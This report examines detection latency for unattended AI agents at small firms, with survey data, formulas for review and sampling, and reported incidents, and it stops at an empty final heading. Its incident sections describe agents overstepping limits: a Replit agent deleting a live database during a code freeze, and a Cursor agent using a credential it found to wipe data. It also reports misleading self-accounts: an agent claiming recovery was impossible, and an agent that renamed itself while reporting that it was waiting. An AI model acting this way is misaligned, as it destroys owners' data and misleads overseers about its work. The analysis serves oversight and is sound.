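# How long failures of unattended AI agents go unnoticed in small organisations

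## Unattended AI agents and the small organisations that run them

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that acts through tools such as email, databases or payment systems and chooses its own next steps. An agent can send an email itself, whereas a chatbot drafts one for a person to send. Small organisations (here, those with fewer than 50 staff and nobody whose main job is security or monitoring) now use agents to answer customers, enter invoices and change computer systems, often after everyone has gone home. If an agent goes wrong at night, it can continue until someone notices. The time this takes, called the detection latency, depends on the organisation's hours and habits as well as on the software.

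### How an agent works

The language model inside an agent only reads and writes text. Ordinary software does the rest, and it starts by sending the model a description of the job, a list of tools, and the format for requesting each one. If a customer asks where a parcel is, the model writes a request to look up the order. The software runs the look-up and returns the courier's tracking status. The model then writes a request to send a reply, and the software sends the reply. This exchange continues until the model writes that the job is finished or the software reaches a limit on steps or spending. Because nobody fixes the order of the steps in advance, an agent can handle an unusual request, but its possible mistakes are hard to list.

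Most tools need a credential, which is a password or a long secret string that a mail service or accounting program accepts in place of a login. Each credential carries permissions, which limit what the agent can do regardless of its instructions. For example, ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, says in *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026) that an agent for summarising and routing emails should not have permission to write to a database or delete from it. In a small firm it is tempting to give the agent the owner's own login, which gives it access to everything the owner can access.

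The agent also needs a schedule or a trigger to start it. A schedule starts it at a set time, such as 2 a.m. every night, and a trigger starts it when something happens, such as a new message arriving in an inbox.

The software around an agent can keep a log, a file that records when the agent took each action, which tool it used, what it used the tool on, and whether the tool returned an error. According to the trade site IT Brief UK, one thing a company needs to govern an agent is a record of the systems it has accessed. A log only helps if somebody reads it, whereas an alert is a message that software sends to a person when some condition is met, such as three failed logins in a row. Someone has to think of the condition first, and few of the conditions people think of would catch a polite, well-formed email with the wrong delivery date.

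### What "unattended" covers

An agent is unattended when nobody watches its actions as they happen. Agents that run overnight are usually unattended. An agent that answers an inbox around the clock is unattended even during office hours if the staff nearby aren't reading its replies. A coding agent is unattended when someone asks it to repair the website's checkout page, leaves for lunch or for the day, and comes back to work that is finished or appears to be.

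This is how people expect the technology to work. For a survey of 1,878 IT and security practitioners, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, has summarised, the Ponemon Institute defined agentic AI partly by its ability to start and complete tasks "without constant oversight". (The definition also requires that the system learn on its own, which an agent in the present sense need not do.)

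Some agents run unattended because nobody knows they are there. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 82% of enterprises had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, although 68% reported high confidence that they could see their agents. About half of the respondents said such agents turn up in internal scripts, and 40% said they turn up in bought-in software with built-in automation. Bought-in software seems the more likely source for a small firm, because someone can add an agent just by ticking a box in the help-desk program.

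### A ten-person firm

A hypothetical firm of ten people sells bicycle parts online and runs three AI agents. The staff work from 9 to 5 on weekdays, so the office is empty for 128 of the week's 168 hours, including 64 in a row from Friday evening to Monday morning. Nobody at the firm has the job of watching software.

One unattended agent answers 200 customer emails a day. It can read the shared inbox, look up orders and send replies. If emails arrived evenly around the clock, the agent would send about 530 replies between closing time on Friday and opening time on Monday.

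Another agent enters 30 supplier invoices a day. For each one, it opens the attached document, copies the supplier, amount and bank details into the accounting program, and prepares the payment. The owner then releases the payments at the bank, but sees only a list of names and sums and does not normally open the invoices.

The last agent reorders stock. At 2 a.m. every night it compares what is on the shelves with recent sales and sends purchase orders to suppliers, so it runs three times over a weekend before anyone is back at a desk.

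### Failure, misbehaviour and attack

People use the phrase "the agent went rogue" for at least three things: failure, misbehaviour and attack. A failure is an agent doing its job badly or not doing it. For example, an invoice agent might read £1,250.00 as £125,000, or a stock agent might order no brake pads for a fortnight because its password has expired. Misbehaviour is an agent acting outside its owner's instructions or permissions, such as an email agent promising a furious customer a refund despite instructions never to do so. In an attack, an outsider causes the harm on purpose, perhaps by stealing the agent's credentials or by sending an email containing instructions to change a supplier's bank details.

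This report is about AI agents that fail or misbehave, and it discusses attacks mainly for comparison. Noticing an attack is a different problem, because an attacker usually wants to stay hidden and adapts to whatever the firm is watching for. Agents can also do plenty of damage without an attacker. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 such cases. Cyera sells products for controlling agents and has a reason to look for these cases, so the number is weak evidence of how common they are, but it does show that they happen.

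The three categories are not always easy to separate. If the owner told the email agent to "keep customers happy" and also to follow the returns policy, a generous refund could count as failure or as misbehaviour, depending on which instruction the owner meant to come first. All three can also look the same on Monday morning, as a payment in the queue that should not be there. Somebody has to notice the payment before anyone can work out the cause.

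### How many small firms use AI

The official figures on business use of AI quoted here cover AI of any kind and don't count agents separately. The EU's national statistics offices run a common survey of enterprises with at least ten people, and they count a firm as an AI user if it uses at least one AI technology. A shop that generates pictures for its adverts is therefore counted the same way as a shop whose agent places orders at night. By this measure, the share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu.

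Small firms are well behind larger ones in using AI. Colajanni (2026) found that small and medium-sized firms trailed larger ones in every country considered in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the association of European chambers of commerce. Three sources break down AI use by firm size. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* repeats EU-wide figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, that are already two years old. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) uses Eurostat's 2025 data for Germany. The newest figures are in *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026), from Latvia's statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde.

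| Firms using any AI | Small (10 to 49 staff) | Large | All with 10 or more | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2024 | 11% | 41% | 13.5% | Inzonex |
| Germany, 2025 | 23.1% | 57.0% | 26.0% | *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15.3% | 62.9% | 18.5% | Centrālā statistikas pārvalde |

These numbers go out of date fast. Latvia's overall share grew by 6.3 percentage points in a year, half as much again as the year before. Finland's grew by 17 points, to 55% of enterprises in spring 2026. Among Finnish enterprises with at least 100 employees, it reached 83% (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026).

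The share of small firms that report using AI is roughly an upper limit on the share that run agents, since every agent is AI. The true share could be higher, because the person who fills in the form may not know that the help-desk program now has an agent in it. The common survey also leaves out the many firms with fewer than ten people.

It is even harder to tell how many of the AI users let the software act without a person. In October 2026 the European Commission published a Eurobarometer survey (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026). Of the small, medium and mid-sized companies in it, 42% used AI or "algorithmic management", software that helps managers organise work. Customer service was the most common use, at 47% of users. Most users called their use limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions. A few weeks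 later, Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own.

The two results may be less contradictory than they look. A manager whose agent answers routine emails on its own could still truthfully tell a pollster that people make the company's decisions. The bicycle shop would probably answer yes to the one question and no to the other. All of these figures are consistent with a few per cent of European firms with 10 to 49 staff running an unattended agent, but also with a rather higher or lower share, because none of the surveys included that question.

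According to the Latvian release, 78.2% of large firms and 10.6% of small ones use business intelligence software, which turns a firm's sales and costs into charts. So the typical small firm has no such chart on which a bad week of reordering would stand out.

### The September 2026 survey of agents going wrong

In late September 2026 several outlets reported that over half of UK firms had seen an AI agent go rogue. The figure comes from a Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, a company that sells software for building and managing AI. The survey covered 685 chief information officers (CIOs, the executives in charge of a company's technology) in eight countries (*Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue*, The News International, 2026). It found that 53% of UK CIOs had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% worldwide. This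 is misbehaviour in the terms above, and an agent that stayed within policy but made calculation errors would not obviously count.

The News International gave neither the number of British respondents nor the size of their companies. For an earlier survey in the same series, released by Dataiku (2026) in February, Harris questioned 600 CIOs, 75 of them in the UK, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. If the September sample was built in the same way, the British figure rests on some 80 or 90 people, and chance alone could move it by about 11 percentage points in either direction. The UK would still be above the worldwide average. The September survey almost certainly included no business like the bicycle shop, even if it set no minimum revenue, because a firm of ten people does not have a CIO.

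Dataiku had an interest in the result. Its press releases for 24 September include one announcing that 81% of CIOs had lost oversight of their own agents and another launching a product for tracking and managing agents. This doesn't mean that anyone invented the answers, but a sponsor chooses the questions and the headline.

Other surveys from the same few months give quite different rates, mostly because they ask about different things:

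- Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident” in the last year*, reported a figure from the software company ServiceNow. The phrase "security incident" could take in attacks as well as an agent's own doings.
- Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, covered a survey by the research firm EMA, and "out of scope" is misbehaviour again.
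- CFOtech UK covered one by the vendor Kore.ai, of more than 400 IT leaders at US organisations with 2,000 or more employees. There 79% had needed to reverse something an agent did, and 70% had experienced a failure that their teams could not trace.

Agents seem to go wrong quite often in large companies. The rate in small ones could be lower, since they run fewer agents, or higher, since they probably set them up less carefully.

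Another problem with all of these surveys is that respondents can only report what somebody noticed. The News International took the high British figure as a sign of weak governance in British organisations. It could equally mean that British firms run more agents, or that they catch more of what their agents do. The second explanation seems less likely because only 49% of the UK's CIOs in the same survey could produce a record of what an agent had done. Of the same CIOs, 68% expected that detecting a rogue agent would take more than 24 hours. Their answers are guesses about a hypothetical case, not measurements, and they come from companies with technology departments.

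## What detection latency is and how to calculate it

Detection latency is the time from when an agent first does something wrong or stops doing its job (the onset) until a person recognises that something is wrong. An answer such as "more than 24 hours" means little unless its start and end points are clear.

### The course of one failure

Suppose the bicycle shop's courier changes its tracking page, and the email agent starts giving customers the dispatch date as the delivery date.

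| Event | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Thursday 18:10 | The agent sends its first reply with a wrong date |
| First trace in a log | Thursday 18:10 | The software records the reply next to the courier's data |
| First signal to a person | Monday 10:00 | A customer phones about a missing parcel, and the employee who answers blames the courier |
| Recognition | Tuesday 15:00 | After a third call, the owner reads the sent replies and sees the wrong dates |
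| Stop | Tuesday 15:20 | The owner pauses the agent |
| Repair | Thursday 12:00 | The agent works again, and the affected customers have the right dates |

The detection latency is about 4 days and 21 hours. The stopping time, from recognition until the agent can do no further harm, is 20 minutes. The repair time, from recognition until the agent works again and the firm has fixed the damage, is 45 hours. A customer might well have complained by email on Saturday, but the agent answers the email, so no one at the firm would have seen the complaint.

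Evidence of an error can sit in a log for a long time. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to trace where the error entered in 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together on a task. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before a visible symptom was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The paper also discusses an earlier example, in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. Anyone reading the log could have seen that the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

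People are often the first to report a failure, even where there is plenty of monitoring. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents before any automatic monitor did, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. A ten-person firm has far fewer monitors, so people probably report a larger share of its incidents first.

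### Related measures

Mean time to detect is the average detection latency over several failures. For example, Datadog's *What Is MTTR* takes five security incidents that went unnoticed for 88.75 hours in total, a mean of 17.75 hours. Dwell time, a term from computer security, is how long an intruder has been inside a system before anyone finds out. It starts at the break-in, which may come well before any harm.

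Detection latency ends when someone recognises the failure. At Microsoft, according to Chen and colleagues, the next steps are triage (finding the right team), diagnosis (finding the cause) and mitigation (ending the effects). At the bicycle shop, triage means asking whoever set up the agent. The only direct comparison of detection and repair times comes from a personal-assistant agent that one person operates on a single Mac. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied 22 silent failures in that agent, in which every automatic indicator stayed normal or no usable signal reached a person. Detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair.

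A short detection latency does not guarantee a good outcome. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases of people and agents failing to work together, 152 of them as failures that go undetected. Separate categories cover users who see the problem too late to prevent the immediate consequence and users who try to stop the agent but fail. Faster detection alone would not have helped users in the last category.

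### Hard cases

Detection latency continues until someone notices the failure, so an alert that nobody reads does not end it. In one of Wu's incidents, a component could not find a file and switched to a cruder way of working. It logged the switch immediately, but the line "scrolled past unread". The fault lasted five days, all of which count as detection latency.

A message that somebody reads but cannot use is harder to classify. On two consecutive days the same system failed to produce its evening digest and reported only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which did not reveal the cause, an exhausted free quota. Wu counts this as a silent failure because the alert contained nothing to act on. Under the definition used here, the failure is detected once someone reads the message and recognises that something is wrong, even if they do not know what, but not if they dismiss it as a passing glitch.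 Wu accepts that reasonable observers might classify two or three of the incidents differently.

The same distinction applies to the longest case in the study, a backup that failed for 60 days. The operators seem to have spent several weeks of that time testing different explanations, so they must have known something was wrong. This means the detection latency was shorter than 60 days.

Detection latency ends when someone in a position to have the agent stopped recognises the fault, so a customer complaint that nobody believes does not end it. An extreme example is Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, though it was ordinary software and not an AI agent. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes how the Post Office treated Horizon's figures as the truth, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. Sub-postmasters had been complaining about the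 system for years. The times of the first complaint and of recognition are both worth recording, because a firm with a long gap between them needs to take complaints more seriously and would gain little from extra alerts.

A slow decline may have no clear onset. Bajaj cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while the variety of the system's output fell by a factor of 6.5. The practical solution is to choose a threshold in advance, such as 4% of replies wrong in a week, and count latency from the first week above it. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, and a lower threshold gives an earlier onset and therefore a longer latency for the same events, so two latencies are comparable only if they use the same threshold.

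### Reviewing the agent's work at intervals

Suppose that someone reviews an agent's work every T days, and that a fault is equally likely to start at any time between two reviews. On average the fault waits T/2 days for the next review. If each review catches it with probability s, it takes 1/s reviews on average to catch it, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. All but the last of those reviews are misses, and each miss costs another T days. So

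mean latency = T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2).

Mean latency is 3.5 days if a weekly review always catches the fault, and 10.5 days if it catches the fault half the time.

| Mean latency in days | Always catches it (s = 1) | Catches it half the time (s = 0.5) | Catches it one time in ten (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily review | 0.5 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Weekly review | 3.5 | 10.5 | 66.5 |
| Review every 30 days | 15 | 45 | 285 |

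A quick daily check that catches half of the faults finds them sooner on average than a weekly review that catches every fault. When s, the share of faults each review catches, is 0.5 or less, doubling it always reduces the mean latency a bit more than halving T, the time between reviews. For a weekly review with s = 0.5, doubling s reduces the mean to 3.5 days, while halving T reduces it to 5.25 days. Once s is close to 1, only more frequent reviews help.

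Safety engineers have the same problem with equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, which can break without anyone knowing until the next test or the next emergency. *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (Lundteigen and Rausand) calculates how long such a device has been broken, on average, when a test finds the fault. For a single component, this is half the test interval, which agrees with the formula above when s = 1. For a device with three components that keeps working until two have failed, it is a third of the interval, because the second failure tends to come late in the interval.

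Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that s can mean either the chance that a test catches a fault that is present or the share of faults that the test can catch at all. The formula above uses the chance and assumes that it is the same at every review. If s is instead a share, a weekly review with s = 0.5 catches half of the faults after 3.5 days on average and never catches the others. Rausand and Lundteigen account for those others by adding a less frequent, more thorough inspection. If the bicycle shop's accountant finds all the remaining faults in a yearly audit, those faults last half a year on average, and the mean over all faults is about 93 days, compared with 10.5 days under the formula above.

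The share seems to matter a lot for AI agents. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) examined 24 incidents in the same personal-assistant system to see which ones an automatic reader of its output could have caught. Sixteen, such as a process that had silently stopped, left nothing to find in the text that reached the user. For these, s is zero however often somebody checks the text, although a person might still notice that an expected message had not arrived. More generally, Bajaj notes that if none of the measurements in use responds to a fault, the mean time to detect it is infinite until somebody adds a new measurement or looks in another way.

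A human reviewer probably makes both kinds of error. If a phone call distracts an owner from a wrong date, they may well catch the next one. But an owner who doesn't know the returns policy will miss a wrong refund every week.

### Reading a sample of the output

Many owners don't hold a review at all, but read a few of the agent's messages each day. Suppose that the agent produces n outputs a day, of which a fraction f are faulty. Someone reads a fraction p of the outputs, picked at random, and spots a faulty one with probability s. The reader then spots n × p × f × s faulty outputs a day on average, so

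mean latency ≈ 1/(n p f s) days.

The bicycle shop's agent sends 200 emails a day. If the owner reads 10 of them, 2% of the replies are wrong, and the owner spots half of the wrong replies that come up, then

1/(200 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5) = 1/0.1 = 10 days.

The agent sends 4 wrong replies a day, so about 40 go out in the 10 days before the owner notices. If nobody reads emails at the weekend, the owner takes two weeks to notice, and the number rises to 56.

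The formula for reviews gives the same result. Reading ten emails a day is a daily review, and each email has a 1% chance of being both wrong and spotted by the owner. The chance of catching the fault on a given day is therefore 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. With T = 1 and s = 0.096, the mean latency is again about 10 days.

The two formulas no longer agree when an agent fails completely. If every reply is wrong, the sampling formula gives 0.2 days, but an owner who reads once a day will take half a day on average to notice, because they won't see the fault until the next reading. The review formula is therefore the right one for sudden, total failures.

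The number of wrong replies before detection is the number of wrong replies a day, n × f, multiplied by the latency. This product is 1/(p s), so it doesn't depend on the volume of email or the error rate. An agent that makes half as many mistakes takes twice as long to catch, so it sends the same number of wrong replies before detection.

| Change at the bicycle shop | Mean latency | Wrong replies sent by then |
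|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 days | 40 |
| The agent makes half as many mistakes | 20 days | 40 |
| The owner reads 20 emails a day instead of 10 | 5 days | 20 |
| The owner spots every wrong reply among the 10 | 5 days | 20 |
| The owner reads 10 emails about refunds, where 10% of the replies are wrong | 2 days | 8 |
| The owner reads all 200 emails | half a day | 2 |

Reading every email shortens detection latency the most, but at a minute each it would take the owner more than three hours a day, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. The owner's attention would also probably flag long before the end.

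Of the changes that take no extra time, reading the replies most likely to be wrong helps the most. The figures in the table assume that the shop gets 20 emails a day about refunds and that half of all wrong replies are to those emails. If so, an owner who reads only refund replies catches the fault five times as fast. But if the mistakes are all about delivery dates, that owner will never see one. It seems sensible to choose most of the ten from risky kinds of email and pick the rest at random.

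The sampling formula also assumes that faulty replies are spread evenly, so that a random sample is representative. An owner who always reads the ten most recent emails at 4 p.m. could miss a fault that affects only replies sent at night. The formula further assumes that the owner will recognise a fault from a single wrong reply. An owner who dismisses the first as a one-off and acts on the second will take 20 days instead of 10.

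### Why averages mislead

Both formulas give a mean, which is useful for comparing routines but a poor guide to any particular failure, because latency varies by chance even when the routine stays the same. If a weekly review catches a fault half the time, the mean latency is 10.5 days, but half of all faults are found within 7 days and one in ten goes unnoticed for more than about 24.

Real incidents vary widely in length, and a few very long ones can dominate the average. Datadog's mean of 17.75 hours could come from five similar incidents, or from four that lasted an hour and one that lasted 84.75 hours. Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* draws on more than 10,000 public reports of software incidents from about 600 organisations. Nash plotted incident durations at individual companies, and none of the distributions looked like a bell curve.

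Nash then simulated a product that shortens every incident by 10%, and compared average durations with and without it. In many comparisons the average was longer with the product, and in many others the improvement looked much larger than 10%. Only a company with thousands of incidents came close to a reliable answer. These are durations of whole incidents, not detection latencies, but the statistical problem is the same. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, also used simulations and came to the same conclusion, that such averages are poorly suited to making decisions or following trends.

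Average times can appear to show a trend when nothing has changed. Surfing Complexity's blog post *MTTR* (2024) simulates 25 incidents a month from an unchanging distribution with a mean of 15 minutes. The monthly average starts below 5 minutes, jumps to about 12 in the third month, improves steadily until the eighth, and gets much worse in the twelfth. A manager would find a reason for each change, although they are all random. A small firm might have only five failures a year, so its yearly average is even less informative.

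The data behind the average are also unreliable, because somebody has to reconstruct when a failure began after noticing it. Nash calls incident durations "fuzzy on both ends" because people decide when an incident started and finished, often afterwards and by different rules. Datadog lets customers correct the recorded times by hand, because staff forget to declare an incident when they start working on it or to close it at the end. An accurate record gives a range for the onset, from the last output known to be good to the first known to be bad. The firm therefore has to keep its outputs. If the software deletes its log after 30 days, nobody can use the log to show that a fault lasted 60 days.

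Planting a fault avoids the problem because the time of onset is then known exactly. The owner can ask a colleague to slip a wrong reply into the daily sample. After a few dozen such trials, the shop could also estimate s roughly instead of guessing it.

The most serious gap is the failures that nobody has found yet. Wu included only failures that had ended, and says that the true length of the longest ones is therefore unknown. This problem is acute for new users of agents, because a firm that has run an agent for three months cannot have recorded a latency of four months. It is even harder to interpret a record with no detections at all. Wu later built an automatic checker that reads the system's output every day, so it should catch within 24 hours any fault it can detect. It flagged nothing in its first 12 days of full operation. There could have been no faults, or the checker could have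 missed them, and Wu declined to count the result as a success.

Very long latencies and undiscovered failures distort the median less than the mean. Suppose a firm has found seven failures, with latencies of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 60 days. The mean is 11.4 days, because one failure accounts for 60 of the 80 days, while the median is 3 days. If an eighth failure is still undiscovered after 90 days, the true mean is at least 21 days, but the median rises only to 4. It would take many hidden failures to move the median far, though a firm can't rule out having that many.

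The choice between median and mean can make a large difference in practice. The *Industry benchmark report* from the software company incident.io compares the company's customers on measures that include the time between staff updates during serious incidents. The middle customer's figure was 30 minutes when the report used each customer's median, and 310 minutes when it used each customer's mean.

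The median does not show how long the worst cases went unnoticed, and these may cause most of the damage. The incident.io report therefore suggests also tracking the 90th or 95th percentile, the time within which 90% or 95% of failures were detected. Wu proposes that operators of agents publish percentiles of how long their agents' failures went unnoticed. With only five or ten failures, the 90th percentile is roughly the longest latency, so a small firm may as well list every case, with the median and the longest latency underneath.

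Detection latency, even when measured well, is an incomplete measure of harm. On a podcast from Google (2026), Colette Alexander, president of the Resilience in Software Foundation, said that an incident lasting three weeks may hardly affect a business while one lasting ten minutes may hurt it badly. For the bicycle shop, 10 days of wrong delivery dates and 10 days of payments to the wrong supplier have the same detection latency. The list of cases therefore needs another column for what the agent did in that time.

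## Failures that do their harm before anyone could notice

The bicycle shop's wrong delivery dates affect more customers each day, so an owner who notices a day sooner spares that day's customers. Other failures do their harm before a person could react. If an agent deletes the shop's order records in a few seconds, they are gone whether the owner finds out a minute later or on Monday.

### When faster detection helps

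The harm from a failure has two parts:

harm = initial harm + harm per hour × (detection latency + stopping time).

When an agent sends out wrong delivery dates, the first reply does almost no damage, and nearly all the harm builds up over later replies until someone notices. A deletion does nearly all its harm before anyone could notice, and faster detection can't reduce that harm.

Noticing an error sooner can still help if someone can reverse the action. The firm has to notice the error and complete the reversal within the undo window, the period after the action in which a person can still reverse it with little effort or expense.

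Suppose that at 17:10 on a Friday one of the shop's agents confuses two suppliers, Hartley Cycles and Hartley Cycle Parts. If its job is to delete a former supplier's files, it deletes a current supplier's instead. A separate backup, if the shop has one, keeps the deleted files for 30 days. If its job is to schedule payments, it schedules one to the wrong supplier, and the bank will send the money at noon on Monday.

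| When someone notices | Files deleted, separate backup | Files deleted, no backup | Wrong payment, not yet settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one minute | Files restored | Files lost | Payment cancelled |
| Monday, 9:00 | Files restored | Files lost | Payment cancelled |
| After 60 days | Files lost | Files lost | Money gone, unless the supplier returns it |

Cutting the latency from 60 days to a weekend saves the payment and the files that had a backup. Cutting it further, to one minute, changes none of the outcomes in the table. For a single action, faster detection mostly helps when it lets the shop notice the failure before the undo window closes. After that, it still lets the shop warn people and start rebuilding its records sooner, but the loss has already happened.

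### Four reported deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service that writes and hosts software on request. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a small business for software founders. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software. SaaStr's own account, *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, lists 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles among the losses. At the time, Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. An agent with permission to change test data could therefore also delete real data.

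Lemkin noticed the deletion within a day. Particle News' *Replit CEO apologizes and rolls out guardrails after AI deleted production database* dates it to 18 July, and he posted about it that day. The agent wrote that recovery was impossible, and Lemkin seems to have believed it. But The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that returns an app and its database to an earlier state. On 19 July Lemkin found that the rollback worked, and it restored all the records.

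It was possible to undo the deletion the whole time, but Lemkin could have missed the chance if he had taken the agent's word that it wasn't. An owner in this position should check with the hosting company or in its documentation. According to heise online, Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work on an app that was only a demo. SaaStr gives 100 hours as the time spent building before the deletion, so he probably lost less.

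The next owner noticed sooner but suffered more harm. PocketOS, a small business that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database on Friday 24 April 2026. The fullest account is by its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test copy of the system. It ran into a problem with a credential, looked for another, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that credential to add and remove web domains, but it also gave permission to delete disks at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The agent sent Railway a single command, which Crane says deleted the live database and the backups on the same disk in nine seconds.

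Within 10 minutes Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest of the data. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). The deletion went unnoticed for at most 10 minutes, but the business went without its recent data for about three days.

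*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Railway employee Abdelwahab, gives the company's side. The two accounts agree on the command and on where the credential came from. Crane wrote that every Railway credential gives full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and concedes that the sign-up steps did not make it obvious which to choose. Crane also believed that the backups were gone, whereas Abdelwahab says that they only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies at another site in case of disaster.

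According to Abdelwahab, someone who deleted a disk through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but a program that sent the same command through the API, the interface that software uses, had no time to do so. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to both. That would have been enough for Crane, but not for the bicycle shop. If an agent deleted the shop's database at 17:10 on a Friday, the 48 hours would end on Sunday, almost 16 hours before anyone came back to work.

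In September 2026 an individual developer reported an even larger deletion. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The only source for the story is the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a testing environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files, so the developer could not recover the file history. There seems to have been no copy on another machine.

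In this case the harm built up over time, as the agent deleted about 470 files a second. A developer who was watching and stopped the agent after 10 seconds would still have lost about 4,700 files. One who was away at lunch would have had no practical chance to stop the deletion.

The best-known case of the autumn, the deletion of the finished second season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, may not have involved an agent. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported, from unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff let an agent onto its server and that the agent deleted the edited episodes. Tom's Hardware then covered the case in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (15 October 2026). Aftonbladet put the loss at hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality show?*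 (2026). But the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the show by mistake and that no AI was involved, according to Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026).

TV4's programme director made the denial under their own name, and nobody has publicly backed the other version, so it seems wrong to count this as an agent failure. It is still a useful example of a deletion. TV4 said the backup had failed, which left no finished edit to restore. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but the premiere has moved to 2027. TV4 is a national broadcaster and presumably had more technical help than a ten-person firm.

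### Runaway costs

Unlike the harm from a deletion, a bill keeps growing for as long as the agent runs. In May 2026 a hobbyist had an agent scan DN42, a network that enthusiasts run to practise the technology behind the internet. The agent rented large servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours. The main first-hand record is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by Lan Tian (2026), a member of the network.

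The agent could rent servers without a spending limit or anyone's approval. According to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), it chose five machines with 48 processors each for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. Each time the set-up produced errors, the agent repeated it and created duplicate servers. The operator noticed the charges after about a day and shut the agent down, and AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Cross wrongly identifies Lan Tian as the operator, so details that only Cross gives deserve some caution.

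If the spending was steady, it came to about $272 an hour, and an operator who noticed after one hour would have saved more than $6,000. The bill would not have warned the operator in time, because cloud billing figures run roughly a day behind this kind of spending, as Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. Members of DN42 noticed the agent while it was still running, because it was posting in their chat channels and sending heavy traffic. They tried to mislead it and wear it out but could not shut it down, so their noticing did not end the detection latency as defined here.

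*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the other, much faster case, in which an agent at a large global financial-services company spent about $50,000 in under an hour. Churchill takes the case from Help Net Security's coverage of a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant, Google's security business. The company is anonymous, so the story is hard for outsiders to check.

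The agent's job was to resolve anomalies in the company's ledger, and it had permission to read and change the billing databases. It came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid requests and disrupting live transactions. It is not publicly known who noticed the failure or how.

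At that rate each minute cost more than $800, so even a ten-minute latency would have been expensive. An agent that spent as fast from Friday evening to Monday morning would run up $3.2 million, though a small firm's bank or supplier would presumably refuse further charges long before then. A more realistic figure for a small firm is the $14,000 bill that thieves ran up in a day using a three-person agency's stolen credentials, in an attack Wiggers mentions.

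How quickly someone notices runaway costs matters, but checking once or twice a day is too slow to make much difference. A spending cap works even if nobody notices the problem. AWS forgave 71% of the hobbyist's bill, but as a favour that it would be unwise to count on.

### Which permissions make detection latency irrelevant

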